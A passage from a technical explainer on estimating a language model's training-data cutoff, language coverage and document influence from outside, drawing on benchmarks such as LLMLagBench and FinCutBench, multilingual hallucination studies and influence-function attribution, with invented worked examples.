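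The perplexity method dates a model's typical copy of Wikipedia, which can be a poor guide to when its data ends. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested it on 13 pretrained-only models with known cutoffs and found that it was off by 2.71 years on average. Their own method uses verb tense. A model should give a high probability to "was" after "In 1960 there", and to "will" when the year is in the future. They estimate the cutoff as the first year for which present and future forms are together more probable than past ones. This estimate was off by 0.85 years on average. A version that adds the month did slightly better overall, but it placed the end of one OLMo 2 model's data in January 2029, about five years too late. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide.

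### Questions about the news

*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) needs only a model's answers to estimate when its training data ends. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They checked every question by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. For example, they kept a question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death but rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

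The prompt tells the model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 2 by how well it matches the correct one, and separately records whether the model declined to answer. An algorithm called PELT then looks for changepoints, dates at which the average score shifts. It divides the series into segments and minimises a total cost:

total cost = misfit within the segments + penalty × number of changepoints

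Without the penalty, the algorithm could put every question in its own segment and fit the scores perfectly.

### Locating a boundary in ten months of answers

Suppose a model's accuracy on questions about ten successive months is as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 68% | 70% | 56% | 44% | 30% | 31% | 29% | 30% |

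The misfit here is the sum of squared differences between each month's accuracy and the average for its segment. With no changepoint, the average is 50 and the misfit is 3,282. The next table shows the best division for each number of changepoints. Each month named in the table starts a new segment.

| Changepoints | Misfit | Total cost, penalty 100 | Total cost, penalty 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,282 | 3,282 | 3,282 |
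| June | 324 | 424 | 624 |
| May and July | 82 | 282 | 682 |
| May, June and July | 10 | 310 | 910 |

A penalty of 300 gives a single boundary in June. A penalty of 100 gives two, in May and July, even though the accuracy falls only once. Two changepoints close together may therefore mark the start and end of one gradual decline.

A different approach is to assume that accuracy stays at a high level, falls in a straight line and then stays at a low level:

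accuracy in month t = low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S)

S is the last month at the high level, and B is the first month at the low level. The fraction is set to 1 before S and 0 after B. The best fit to the invented series has S in April and B in July, with levels of about 70% and 30%. For May, the formula gives 30 + 40 × (7 − 5)/(7 − 4), or about 57%, close to the 56% in the table. The same ten numbers can give a "cutoff" anywhere from April to July, depending on the method and which point of the decline it reports.

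### Grok-4, Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b

Of the 35 models Pęzik and colleagues tested, Grok-4 had the clearest boundary. Its average score was about 1.7 out of 2 for events from 2021 to late 2024. PELT found changepoints on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025, close enough to treat as one boundary, and the share of questions the model declined rose from 6.5% to 77%. Its developer, xAI, reports a cutoff of November 2024, but the model gave November 2023 when asked (October in the paper's table).

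Claude Sonnet 4 had two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024. The second is close to Anthropic's reported cutoff of January 2025. The only boundary for gpt-oss-120b was in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues attribute to OpenAI.

A declined question counts as a failure in the average scores, so they reflect both accuracy and willingness to answer. If every declined question scored zero, dividing the average score by the share of questions answered gives the accuracy on those answered, which is shown in the last column of this table.

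| Model and period | Average score | Declined | Average score when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | about 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120b, after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

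When Claude Sonnet 4 answered, it was as accurate about 2023 and 2024 as about earlier years, so its first boundary comes entirely from declining more questions. It may have learned fewer facts about those years and recognised which ones it lacked, or it may have become more cautious about recent events. The scores of gpt-oss-120b fell even on questions it answered, which is better evidence of missing text. Because the model focuses on technical subjects, its corpus could extend into 2024 but contain little news from the last months it covers.

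Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two boundaries may have had a first round of pretraining that ended early, followed by training on a limited amount of newer text. Van Adrichem and colleagues found an example in the smaller OLMo 2 model. Its verb-tense date was 2021 after the first stage of pretraining and 2023 after the second, which used a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text.

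This explanation may not fit Claude Sonnet 4, however. Thirteen of the 35 models, from nine developers, have a changepoint in February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same month. The questions may have become harder at that point, or a source of text that many developers use may have shrunk. Some of the highest-scoring models, including Grok-4, show no drop there, as one would expect if harder questions mainly affected weaker models.

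### Boundaries of current models

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for changes in difficulty. The benchmark has 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the US market. One asks on which of four days in August 2024 the S&P 500 had its lowest close. The model answers each question three times and must choose one of the four options each time.

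Li and colleagues first test whether accuracy falls significantly at any point in the months around a model's release. If it does, they fit the three-phase curve described above and report B, the month in which accuracy reaches its low level. They then repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the date varies. The last column below gives the middle 90% of the resulting dates.

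| Model | Developer's knowledge cutoff | Measured boundary | Range when resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
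| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | None found | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None found | March 2026 | February to June 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | None found | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | None found | December 2025 | February 2025 to January 2026 |

Li and colleagues checked whether the later questions were harder by giving the questions to four Qwen2.5 models released before the test periods. The accuracy of these older models fell by 3 to 5 percentage points between the first and last four months of each period. The accuracy of GPT-6 Astra fell by 50 points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 47, so harder questions explain little of their decline. They could explain a larger share of the decline for Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose accuracy fell by only 10 points.

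The two OpenAI models seem to have learned facts from after their reported cutoffs, and OpenAI discloses that it collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as August 2026. But the size of the gap between the estimated and reported cutoffs depends on how the boundary is defined. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, and its reported cutoff lies between the two. June was the latest month the method could have returned for this model, because the test period ended with its release in July. Claude Haiku 5.5's estimated cutoff matches its reported one exactly, but its accuracy had also been falling since October 2025.

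Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5 has reliable knowledge through February 2025 and training data through July 2025. The measured boundary matches the February date, so an outsider who took it as the end of the corpus would be five months too early.

The two Qwen3.5 models in the table came out eight days apart, but their boundaries differ by eight months. Their ranges overlap, so the gap is only weak evidence that Alibaba trained them on different data. The test found no significant decline in accuracy for a third Qwen3.5 model, which has only 4 billion parameters. Its training data must still have an end date, but accuracy can't fall much after that date if the model learned few of the earlier facts.

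### Different facts, different boundaries

A model can have different effective cutoffs for different kinds of facts. Claude Haiku 5.5's cutoff was March 2026 for questions about market movements, June for industries, and August, the latest month possible, for macroeconomics and policy. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) therefore measures the cutoff on the model's intended task, in this case interpreting monthly US economic data. It gives a model only a date, asks repeatedly what happened next, and finds the last month for which the model still tends to recall an outcome.

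Twelve models had measurable cutoffs, which ranged from December 2023 to October 2025. Of the seven with official dates, five stopped recalling outcomes three to eight months before the official date, one stopped at that date and one stopped a month after it. Three other small models kept giving outcomes for every month, but their answers for past months were no better than chance, so Jia treats their cutoffs as undefined.

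HindsightBench estimates Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff as October 2024, four months before Anthropic's date of February 2025, while FinCutBench's estimate matches Anthropic's date exactly. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because October 2024 is well within FinCutBench's range for that model.

The differences can be much larger. On LLMLagBench's news questions, the last changepoint for Llama 3.3 70B was September 2023, three months before Meta's reported cutoff. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on exact figures such as monthly inflation rates and share prices. Its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021. Fewer pages mention a month-end share price than a major news story, so a model may need years of accumulated text to learn the price.

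### Why recent months look missing

People keep writing about an event online long after it happens. A corpus collected in December contains only the first reports of an event from that month, while for an event from the previous spring it also contains follow-up articles, encyclopedia entries and passing mentions. The corpus therefore has less text about the last months before the cutoff, even if the developer collected everything available.

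In a hypothetical example, each event produces 60 pages in its first month and 20 in each later month, and the corpus ends in December. A model that needs 100 pages to learn an event will learn events up to October, since an October event has 60 + 20 + 20 pages. A smaller model that needs 200 pages will learn events only up to May. The two models would appear to have cutoffs five months apart, though they were trained on the same text.

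Some of LLMLagBench's results fit this pattern. Google reports a cutoff of August 2024 for both sizes of Gemma 3 that Pęzik and colleagues tested, but the last changepoint was May 2024 for the model with 27 billion parameters and January 2024 for the one with 4 billion. For Llama 3.1, the last changepoint was September 2023 with 70 billion parameters and March 2023 with 8 billion. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained on Chinese text up to 1840. The model's predictions of later-written accounts began to worsen for events before 1840, partly because the court records for the two decades before that date were compiled only in 1856.

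Old text can also keep a model from giving a newer fact that it has learned. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025, which changed the correct answers to many questions about places. Most models that had learned about the reform still gave the old answer to a plain question, probably because the corpus contained much more text about the old administrative divisions. Questions about new events, such as a death, avoid this problem because they have no earlier answer.

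### Refusals and guesses

Training a model to decline questions about events after a stated date can create a boundary where the model still has knowledge. Li and colleagues repeated their questions about January to September 2026 with "I don't know" as a fifth option. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 3.5%, because it declined 96.4% of the time. When it did answer, it was right 98.4% of the time. If it had picked at random among the four options whenever it lacked the fact in the first test, it would have known about 38% of the answers:

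(0.538 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.38

A test that let the model decline to answer would have found almost none of this knowledge. The real figure could be somewhat lower, because the model could sometimes rule out an option without knowing the answer.

In LLMLagBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of questions about events after a changepoint in June 2024. Google reports a cutoff of January 2025, but the model's output gave July 2024, so the boundary could reflect a date it learned to state. However, HindsightBench also placed the cutoffs of the two Gemini 2.5 models it tested seven to eight months before Google's date. Sparse training data from late 2024 may therefore partly explain the early boundary.

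Guessable questions have the opposite effect, because a model can answer them correctly even when they concern events after its data ends. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of asking who won a tennis semi-final when the question names both players. Economic figures are particularly easy to guess because they change slowly. Repeating the previous month's value would have given the right option for 47% of Qian and colleagues' numerical questions, so they left those questions out when measuring knowledge. In their questions about US interest rates, "unchanged" was the right answer for 78% of months, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight.

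If the same share of questions is guessable every month, guessing raises the low part of the accuracy curve but doesn't move the boundary. A change in that share can move the boundary or create a false one. For example, if interest rates stopped changing just after a model's data ended, the model could keep answering questions about them as accurately as before for months, because the last rate it learned would still be correct.

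### Asking the model

The easiest method is to ask the model for its cutoff, but the answer is often wrong. In LLMLagBench, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its measured boundary. OpenChat 3.5 gave the same date, which is also the reported cutoff of GPT-3.5. Both models may have learned the date from text written by or about ChatGPT.

Van Adrichem and colleagues traced where OLMo 2 learned which year it is. After pretraining, different prompts produced different years, mostly well before the data ended in 2023. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model consistently gave 2023, which was also the year those examples mentioned most often. The date a chat model gives is therefore mainly evidence about its later training.

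Models' reports of which dated facts they have learned are also unreliable. Qian and colleagues tested models on 2,226 US economic and financial facts from 1999 to 2026. GPT-5 chose the right value for 76% of the facts that were hard to guess, but claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. It answered correctly on 61% of those it said it did not know, compared with about 27% for random guessing. Llama 3.3 erred in the other direction, claiming to know facts dated up to seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. GPT-5's claims of knowledge, however, ended in the third quarter of 2024, which is also when its accuracy fell and the date OpenAI reports.

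Telling a model what date to assume changes how often it labels an answer as prior knowledge more than it changes how often it answers correctly. When Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to answer as if the date were the month before each fact became known, the share of answers it labelled as prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%.

Telling a model that its cutoff is later can have the reverse effect. GPT-4o, with a reported cutoff of October 2023, answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that it may have guessed, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. To rule out a guess, an investigator would need to repeat the test with many unexpected events.

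## What do errors in low-resource languages show about the corpus?

Errors in a low-resource language, one with little digital text, are weak evidence of how much of that language the corpus contained. Some studies find more confabulation in such languages and others find less, partly because they count errors differently. A model can also get a question wrong because it handles the language poorly, even if it learned the fact from English text. Asking the same question in English too helps to show whether the model knows the fact.

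Models can be expected to confabulate more in languages with less text, because facts stated in a small language will more often appear only once in the corpus, or not at all. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted how often each fact appeared in its published corpus. The probability that the model recalled a fact correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of the count. But they measured correct answers, and a model that lacks a fact can decline to answer instead of inventing one.

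### Thirty languages

The largest comparison of confabulation rates found no link between a model's rate in a language and the amount of text in that language. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 11 open models from six families, with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote 51,133 questions from Wikipedia articles in 30 languages. The models wrote long answers, and a detector checked each answer against the source article.

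To build the detector, the researchers machine-translated about 30,000 English texts with marked errors, then trained a version of Llama 3 to label each token as part of an error or not. They measured its accuracy on answers into which GPT-4 had deliberately inserted errors. They then corrected the raw counts for the detector's own mistakes:

invention rate = (P × D) / (R × N)

D is the number of tokens the detector flags, and N is the number of tokens in all the answers. P is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong, and R is the share of wrong tokens that the detector flags. If the detector flags 900 of 10,000 tokens, with P at 0.8 and R at 0.6, the estimated rate of wrong tokens is 12%.

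Averaged over languages, the models' rates of false tokens were between 7% and 12%. Sindhi had the lowest rate, 5.8%, although its Wikipedia has only about 18,000 articles. Hebrew had the highest, 16.8%. The rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) or with the size of its Wikipedia. Models wrote longer answers in languages with more text, so they produced more false tokens in total in those languages, but not more per token.

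Models that support more languages confabulated more, with a correlation of 0.88. A small model covering many languages may have less capacity for facts in each, and the gap between small and large models was wider when they supported more languages. However, the correlation is based on only a handful of model families (p = 0.049), which differ in many other ways, and on the number of languages developers say their models support.

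Sindhi's low rate has other possible explanations. The questions came from each language's own Wikipedia, so models answered different questions in Sindhi and Hebrew. The researchers used only longer articles with many edits, and in a small Wikipedia those probably cover better-known subjects. The detector may also miss more errors in Sindhi. People labeled errors by hand in only five languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish), all with plenty of text. In those five, estimates based on the human labels and on GPT-4's labels agreed fairly well, but nobody made the same check for Sindhi. If the detector caught 30% of wrong Sindhi tokens when the researchers believed it caught 60%, the true rate would be twice their estimate.

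### Icelandic answers to questions about a supplied text

In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) later found the pattern that ul Islam and colleagues did not. Their benchmark, MultiWikiQHalluA, gives a model a Wikipedia text and a question whose answer appears in the text word for word. A detector then flags any part of the model's answer that the text does not support.

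| Model | Flagged tokens, English | Flagged tokens, Icelandic | Answers with a flagged token, English | Answers with a flagged token, Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 3% | 36% | 7% | 60% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 1% | 17% | 2% | 26% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 2% | 20% | 3% | 27% |
| Cogito, 32 billion | 1% | 18% | 1% | 18% |
| Cogito, 70 billion | 2% | 15% | 3% | 19% |

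Error rates for German and Danish were mostly between those for English and Icelandic. This fits the expectation that less text brings more errors, but it is not evidence of missing facts, because the prompt contained the answer. The models may instead have read or written Icelandic poorly, possibly because the corpus contained too little Icelandic text. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) similarly reports that all five models it covers answered questions about the same content less well in languages with fewer resources.

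The detector could also cause part of the difference. Thoresen and Smart warn that it may flag correct text more often in lower-resource languages, where its training data is noisier.

### Low rates in Swahili and Yoruba

In the NoMIRACL benchmark, hallucination rates were lowest overall in Swahili and Yoruba, both low-resource languages. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) tested models with a question and up to ten Wikipedia passages in one of 18 languages. The model had to reply either that the answer was present or "I don't know". In half of the test, none of the passages contained the answer. The hallucination rate is the share of those questions for which the model claimed the answer was present.

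Thakur and colleagues suggest that the questions were easier. A search of a small Wikipedia returns passages that are more obviously irrelevant, so a model can more easily detect that the answer is missing. But their results for Mistral-7B suggest that it was also more likely to answer "I don't know" in these languages, whatever the passages contained. The last column below is the average of the other two, which is the error rate if both kinds of question are equally common.

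| Language | Claimed an answer that was absent | Missed an answer that was present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 8.0% | 25.4% |
| Swahili | 14.8% | 57.6% | 36.2% |
| Yoruba | 23.6% | 50.0% | 36.8% |
| Telugu | 74.0% | 17.6% | 45.8% |

Mistral-7B was therefore worse at the task in Swahili than in English, even though its hallucination rate in Swahili was only about a third as high. It missed more than half of the answers present in the Swahili passages, which easier passages can't explain. Weak performance in a language can also take the opposite form, as in Telugu, where the model too often claimed that an answer was present.

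Abstention still varies with language in newer models. In *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), two Qwen3 models given an ordinary prompt correctly identified more unsolvable mathematics problems in Greek than in English. Under a second prompt, which made every model abstain more, they wrongly rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English.

### How the denominator can reverse a ranking

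Suppose we ask a model 100 questions in each of two languages. In the language with more training text, it attempts every question and writes long answers. In the language with less, it declines 60 questions and answers the rest briefly. The numbers are invented, and the token counts exclude refusals.

| | More text | Less text |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 | 100 |
| Attempted answers | 100 | 40 |
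| Answers with an error | 30 | 16 |
| Tokens in attempted answers | 10,000 | 800 |
| False tokens | 300 | 80 |
| **Errors per question** | **30%** | **16%** |
| **Errors per attempted answer** | **30%** | **40%** |
| **False tokens per token** | **3%** | **10%** |

The model confabulates about half as often per question in the language with less text, but more often per attempted answer or per token. None of these three rates shows the difference most relevant to a coverage gap, which is in the share of questions the model failed to answer correctly. That share is 30% in the language with more text and 76% in the language with less.

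The Icelandic results above include a small reversal of this kind. The larger Cogito model has the lower rate per token (15% against 18%) but the higher rate per answer (19% against 18%), although the second difference is too small to mean much. The denominator also changes how far apart two languages seem. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the Icelandic rate was about twice the Danish rate per token (36% and 17%) but only slightly higher per answer (60% and 52%).

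Tokenizers usually split words from low-resource languages into more pieces. Thoresen and Smart note that this could inflate the error rate per token. The extra pieces cancel out if right and wrong words split equally, so the rate rises only if the wrong words, such as unfamiliar names, split into more pieces than the right ones.

### Detectors, graders and translations

Hallucination detectors do not always get much worse in low-resource languages. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested three detection methods on answers in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' own accuracy fell sharply outside English, while the detectors' accuracy often fell several times less. But a detector trained only on English answers did poorly in other languages, so it needs examples in the language where it will be used.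 Amharic, which has less text than any of these languages, was the hardest of the four languages in *MultiHaluDet* (2026).

Even simple grading is less reliable outside English. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. When they checked by hand, this rule was right more than 95% of the time in English and more than 88% in the other languages. About 10% of their translated questions also had an error, usually in the spelling of a name. A difference of a few points between languages could therefore come from errors in the grading or the questions.

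Even a well-translated English test mostly asks about things that English speakers write about. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on translations of MMLU, a widely used English exam benchmark, and on tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. The rankings on a translated and a native test agreed closely when both covered ordinary school subjects (a rank correlation of up to 0.89). For questions about Swedish people and events, the correlation was only 0.51. Once the researchers accounted for a model's size and its general ability in Swedish, the translated score did not significantly improve predictions of how well it knew facts about Sweden. The test of Swedish facts was also the only one with open-ended answers, which may explain part of the result. Still, translated American exam questions are not a reliable way to find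 gaps in a corpus's coverage of Sweden.

### Asking for the same fact in two languages

Datta and colleagues give an example of a fact that a model has learned but can produce in only some languages. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model correctly named Mertzon as the capital of Irion County, Texas, when asked in English and German, but named other places when asked in Hindi and Bengali.

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, make this comparison on a large scale. They collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams and licensing tests, and had GPT-5.5 translate each one into English. Every model answers both versions, which gives four possible outcomes:

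| Original language | English | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model learned the fact, or guessed |
| Wrong | Right | The model handles the original language poorly, or can't recall the fact in it |
| Right | Wrong | The model recalls the fact only in the original language, or the translation is faulty |
| Wrong | Wrong | The fact is absent from the corpus, too rare to learn, or not recalled in either language |

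They also sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on place. Some, such as those on mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. Others concern regional facts that are well documented in English. A third group, on subjects such as folk practices and local historical figures, depends on facts found mainly in local sources. The four commercial models scored 14.5 percentage points lower on this group than on well-documented regional facts.

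Most open models struggled with regional questions mainly because of the language. Eighteen of the 20 did better on these questions in English than in the original language, by up to 11 points. They lost nearly as many correct answers in the original language on questions with the same answer everywhere. After Romanou and colleagues subtracted that loss, at most 5.8 points remained that were specific to regional facts.

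The commercial models did better in the original language than in English. On questions that depend on local sources, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2% in the original language and 63.3% in English. This suggests it learned many of these facts from local text and recalls them best in that language. Faulty translations probably explain some of the difference, since Gemini also did 5.6 points better in the original language on questions with the same answer everywhere. Subtracting those 5.6 points leaves an advantage of about 6 points, and the same calculation gives 5 to 8 points for the other three commercial models. Testing these models only in English would exaggerate the gaps in their knowledge.

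The facts most likely to be missing are those that models get wrong in both languages. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group score no better than chance on it in either version. They found that 13.6% of the regional questions were knowledge-dark. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares. An error in the official answer would also make a question look knowledge-dark, but poor language skills are a less likely explanation when models also fail in English.

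Results can also differ between countries that share a language. The benefit of asking in Spanish was larger than average for Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and smaller for Panama and Uruguay. A corpus with plenty of Spanish could still contain little about a particular Spanish-speaking country.

A model can fail a question in one language even when its corpus contains the answer in another. For *ECLeKTic* (2025), Goldman, Shaham and colleagues wrote questions from articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedias, such as one on the actor who dubs Brad Pitt in German. When Gemini 2.0 Pro could answer in the article's language, it gave the right answer across all 12 languages only 65% of the time. Telling the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash which language the fact came from raised its figure from 62% to 70%, so some of its earlier errors were failures to recall facts it had learned.

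Measurements inside a model support the same conclusion. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on judging 1,500 claims as true or false in eight languages. Each model's score was how often it rated a true claim above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, yet a probe trained on its internal vectors for the Arabic claims scored 0.871. When the researchers shifted and rotated those vectors to line up with the English ones, without changing any weights, the model's own Arabic score rose to 0.841.

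Across eight models, the average gap between English and the other languages was 0.046. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 0.026 of this to weaker information inside the model and 0.021 to the model's failure to use the information it had. The other languages, which included German, Chinese and Russian, all have a lot of text, so the split could be very different for Yoruba or Sindhi. A successful probe on Arabic claims also doesn't show that the corpus contained those facts in Arabic, because the model may have learned them in English.

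### From an error rate to a share of the corpus

Even an accurate measure of the facts a model is missing in a language does not directly show how much text the corpus contains in that language. For each language, Liu, Wang and colleagues found the document count that best separated the facts OLMo-7B recalled from those it did not. The count was 108 for English, 483 for Greek and 3,485 for Arabic, but only 19 for French and 12 for Spanish. They suggest that the model could draw on English text more easily for languages that share the English alphabet. The same accuracy in Arabic and Spanish could therefore correspond to very different amounts of text.

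*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much English text can make up for a gap in another language. The researchers trained a small English model further on Persian text. In one version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts. On Persian questions with five options each, the model scored 46.6% after training on the full text and 32.4% after training on the filtered text. It scored 26.0% before any Persian training. When the researchers instead removed a similar amount of text at random but kept the sentences about the test facts, the model scored 47.2%.

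English therefore filled only a small part of the gap, and it helped least with local subjects. When the model knew a fact in English, it could also give it in Persian 41.5% of the time for internationally known subjects and 25% of the time for Persian ones, though the second figure comes from only about 24 facts. For a language with a different script, errors about local subjects are probably more useful evidence of missing text than errors about international ones, since English is less likely to hide the gap. However, the model had only 572 million parameters, and larger models may transfer more knowledge between languages.

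An outsider would also need to know the size of the corpus to estimate a language's share of it from the model's errors. One per cent of a trillion tokens and 0.1% of 10 trillion are both 10 billion tokens, so two models might make similar numbers of errors in a language even though its share of one corpus was ten times its share of the other.

To estimate a language's share of the corpus from errors, an investigator would need open-corpus models of similar size, trained on several known amounts of the language. They would also have to give every model the same locally written questions, with checked English versions, and require an answer to each so that differences in how often models decline to answer did not affect the result. No published set of models comes close to this for most low-resource languages. When a developer has published the tokenizer's merge list, the method of Hayase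 and colleagues estimates language shares much more directly, though for the tokenizer's training text rather than the model's.

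## Can an output be traced to training documents, or to their absence?

Researchers who have the corpus can estimate which training documents most affected a model's output. When the output states a fact, these are often not the documents that state it. The estimates also rank only text that was in the corpus, so they can't identify what was missing. Searching the corpus for text similar to an output and testing whether the corpus contained a particular text both come closer to detecting absence, but neither gives strong evidence that the corpus lacked a fact.

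### Estimating the effect of one document

Training-data attribution starts from the question of how a model's output would differ if the developer had left a given document out of the corpus. The direct method is to retrain the model without that document. But C4, a fairly small corpus by current standards, has 365 million passages, and testing them all would take one training run per passage. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate a document's effect on the output using a single trained model.

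Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set out the derivation. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss L over N documents. Now give one document, z, a little extra weight, ε:

θ*(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N adds a copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N removes one. For very small ε, the weights change at this rate:

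dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

∇L is the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss on z changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, a table showing how the slopes of the average loss themselves change. To find the effect on some quantity f, such as the log probability of a certain answer, one more multiplication is needed:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

An invented model has one parameter, θ, and is trained on five "documents", the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The loss on each is ½(θ − z)², so the best θ is their average, 4, and H is 1. The gradient for the last document is 4 − 10 = −6, which makes its influence on θ equal to 6. The estimated effect of removing it is −6/5, or −1.2. The average of the other four numbers is 2.5, so the true effect is −1.5. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it is not exact because it assumes that the effect of a tiny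 change in the document's weight scales linearly up to complete removal.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 quintillion entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. This approximation, EK-FAC, let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

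The formula also assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights, which is rarely true of large models. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a version that always has an inverse. This changes what the formula estimates. It now estimates how the trained model would respond to more weight on a document if it had to stay close to its current weights and outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, likewise interprets the scores as responses to extra weight, not direct predictions of retraining.

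An influence score doesn't show whether a document was in the corpus, because the calculation is the same for a new document as for a second copy of one already there. A document that states a fact can also score close to zero. Grosse and colleagues found that influence almost vanished when a document gave the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt and answer, which fits the reversal curse.

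### Influential passages that don't state the fact

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traces facts through an entire pretraining corpus. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient for each passage into 65,536 numbers, corrects it for curvature and scales it to a standard length. It then scores each passage by how similar its gradient is to the gradient for the answer. The table compares TrackStar with BM25, an ordinary keyword search, on 5,415 facts.

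| | BM25 | TrackStar |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for which the top ten included a passage stating the fact | 84.5% | 51.5% |
| Average rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a top-ten passage | 0.83% | 2.11% |

Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding passages that change the model's answer. The first row is approximate because another model judged whether each passage stated the fact, and it was wrong about 12% of the time.

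Many influential passages seem to affect answers through general associations. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The most influential passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, and the next was a comment on a song with both "Addis Ababa" and "Alemayehu" in its title. When the model answered that Lars Johansson speaks Swedish, the most influential passage was a family record of a Lars Johan Larsson. The model may have guessed both answers from the names. As models grew and trained for longer, the influential passages more often stated the fact, so such guesses may be less common in today's much larger models.

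Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. Only 7.1% of the influential passages stated the answer the model gave, and in many of those cases the answer was arguably right. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the reference answer was "comedian". Far more passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing.

A guess based on partial matches doesn't show that the right fact is missing from the corpus, though we would expect such a guess if it were. Correct answers such as Addis Ababa show the same pattern, and so do facts that the corpus states. For at least a third of the 5,415 facts, keyword search found a supporting passage that was not in TrackStar's top ten. Attribution always ranks some passage first, however weak its effect, so a list of irrelevant passages doesn't show that no relevant one exists. Anyone able to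 run this kind of attribution also has the corpus and can search it for the fact directly.

### Removing the text and training again

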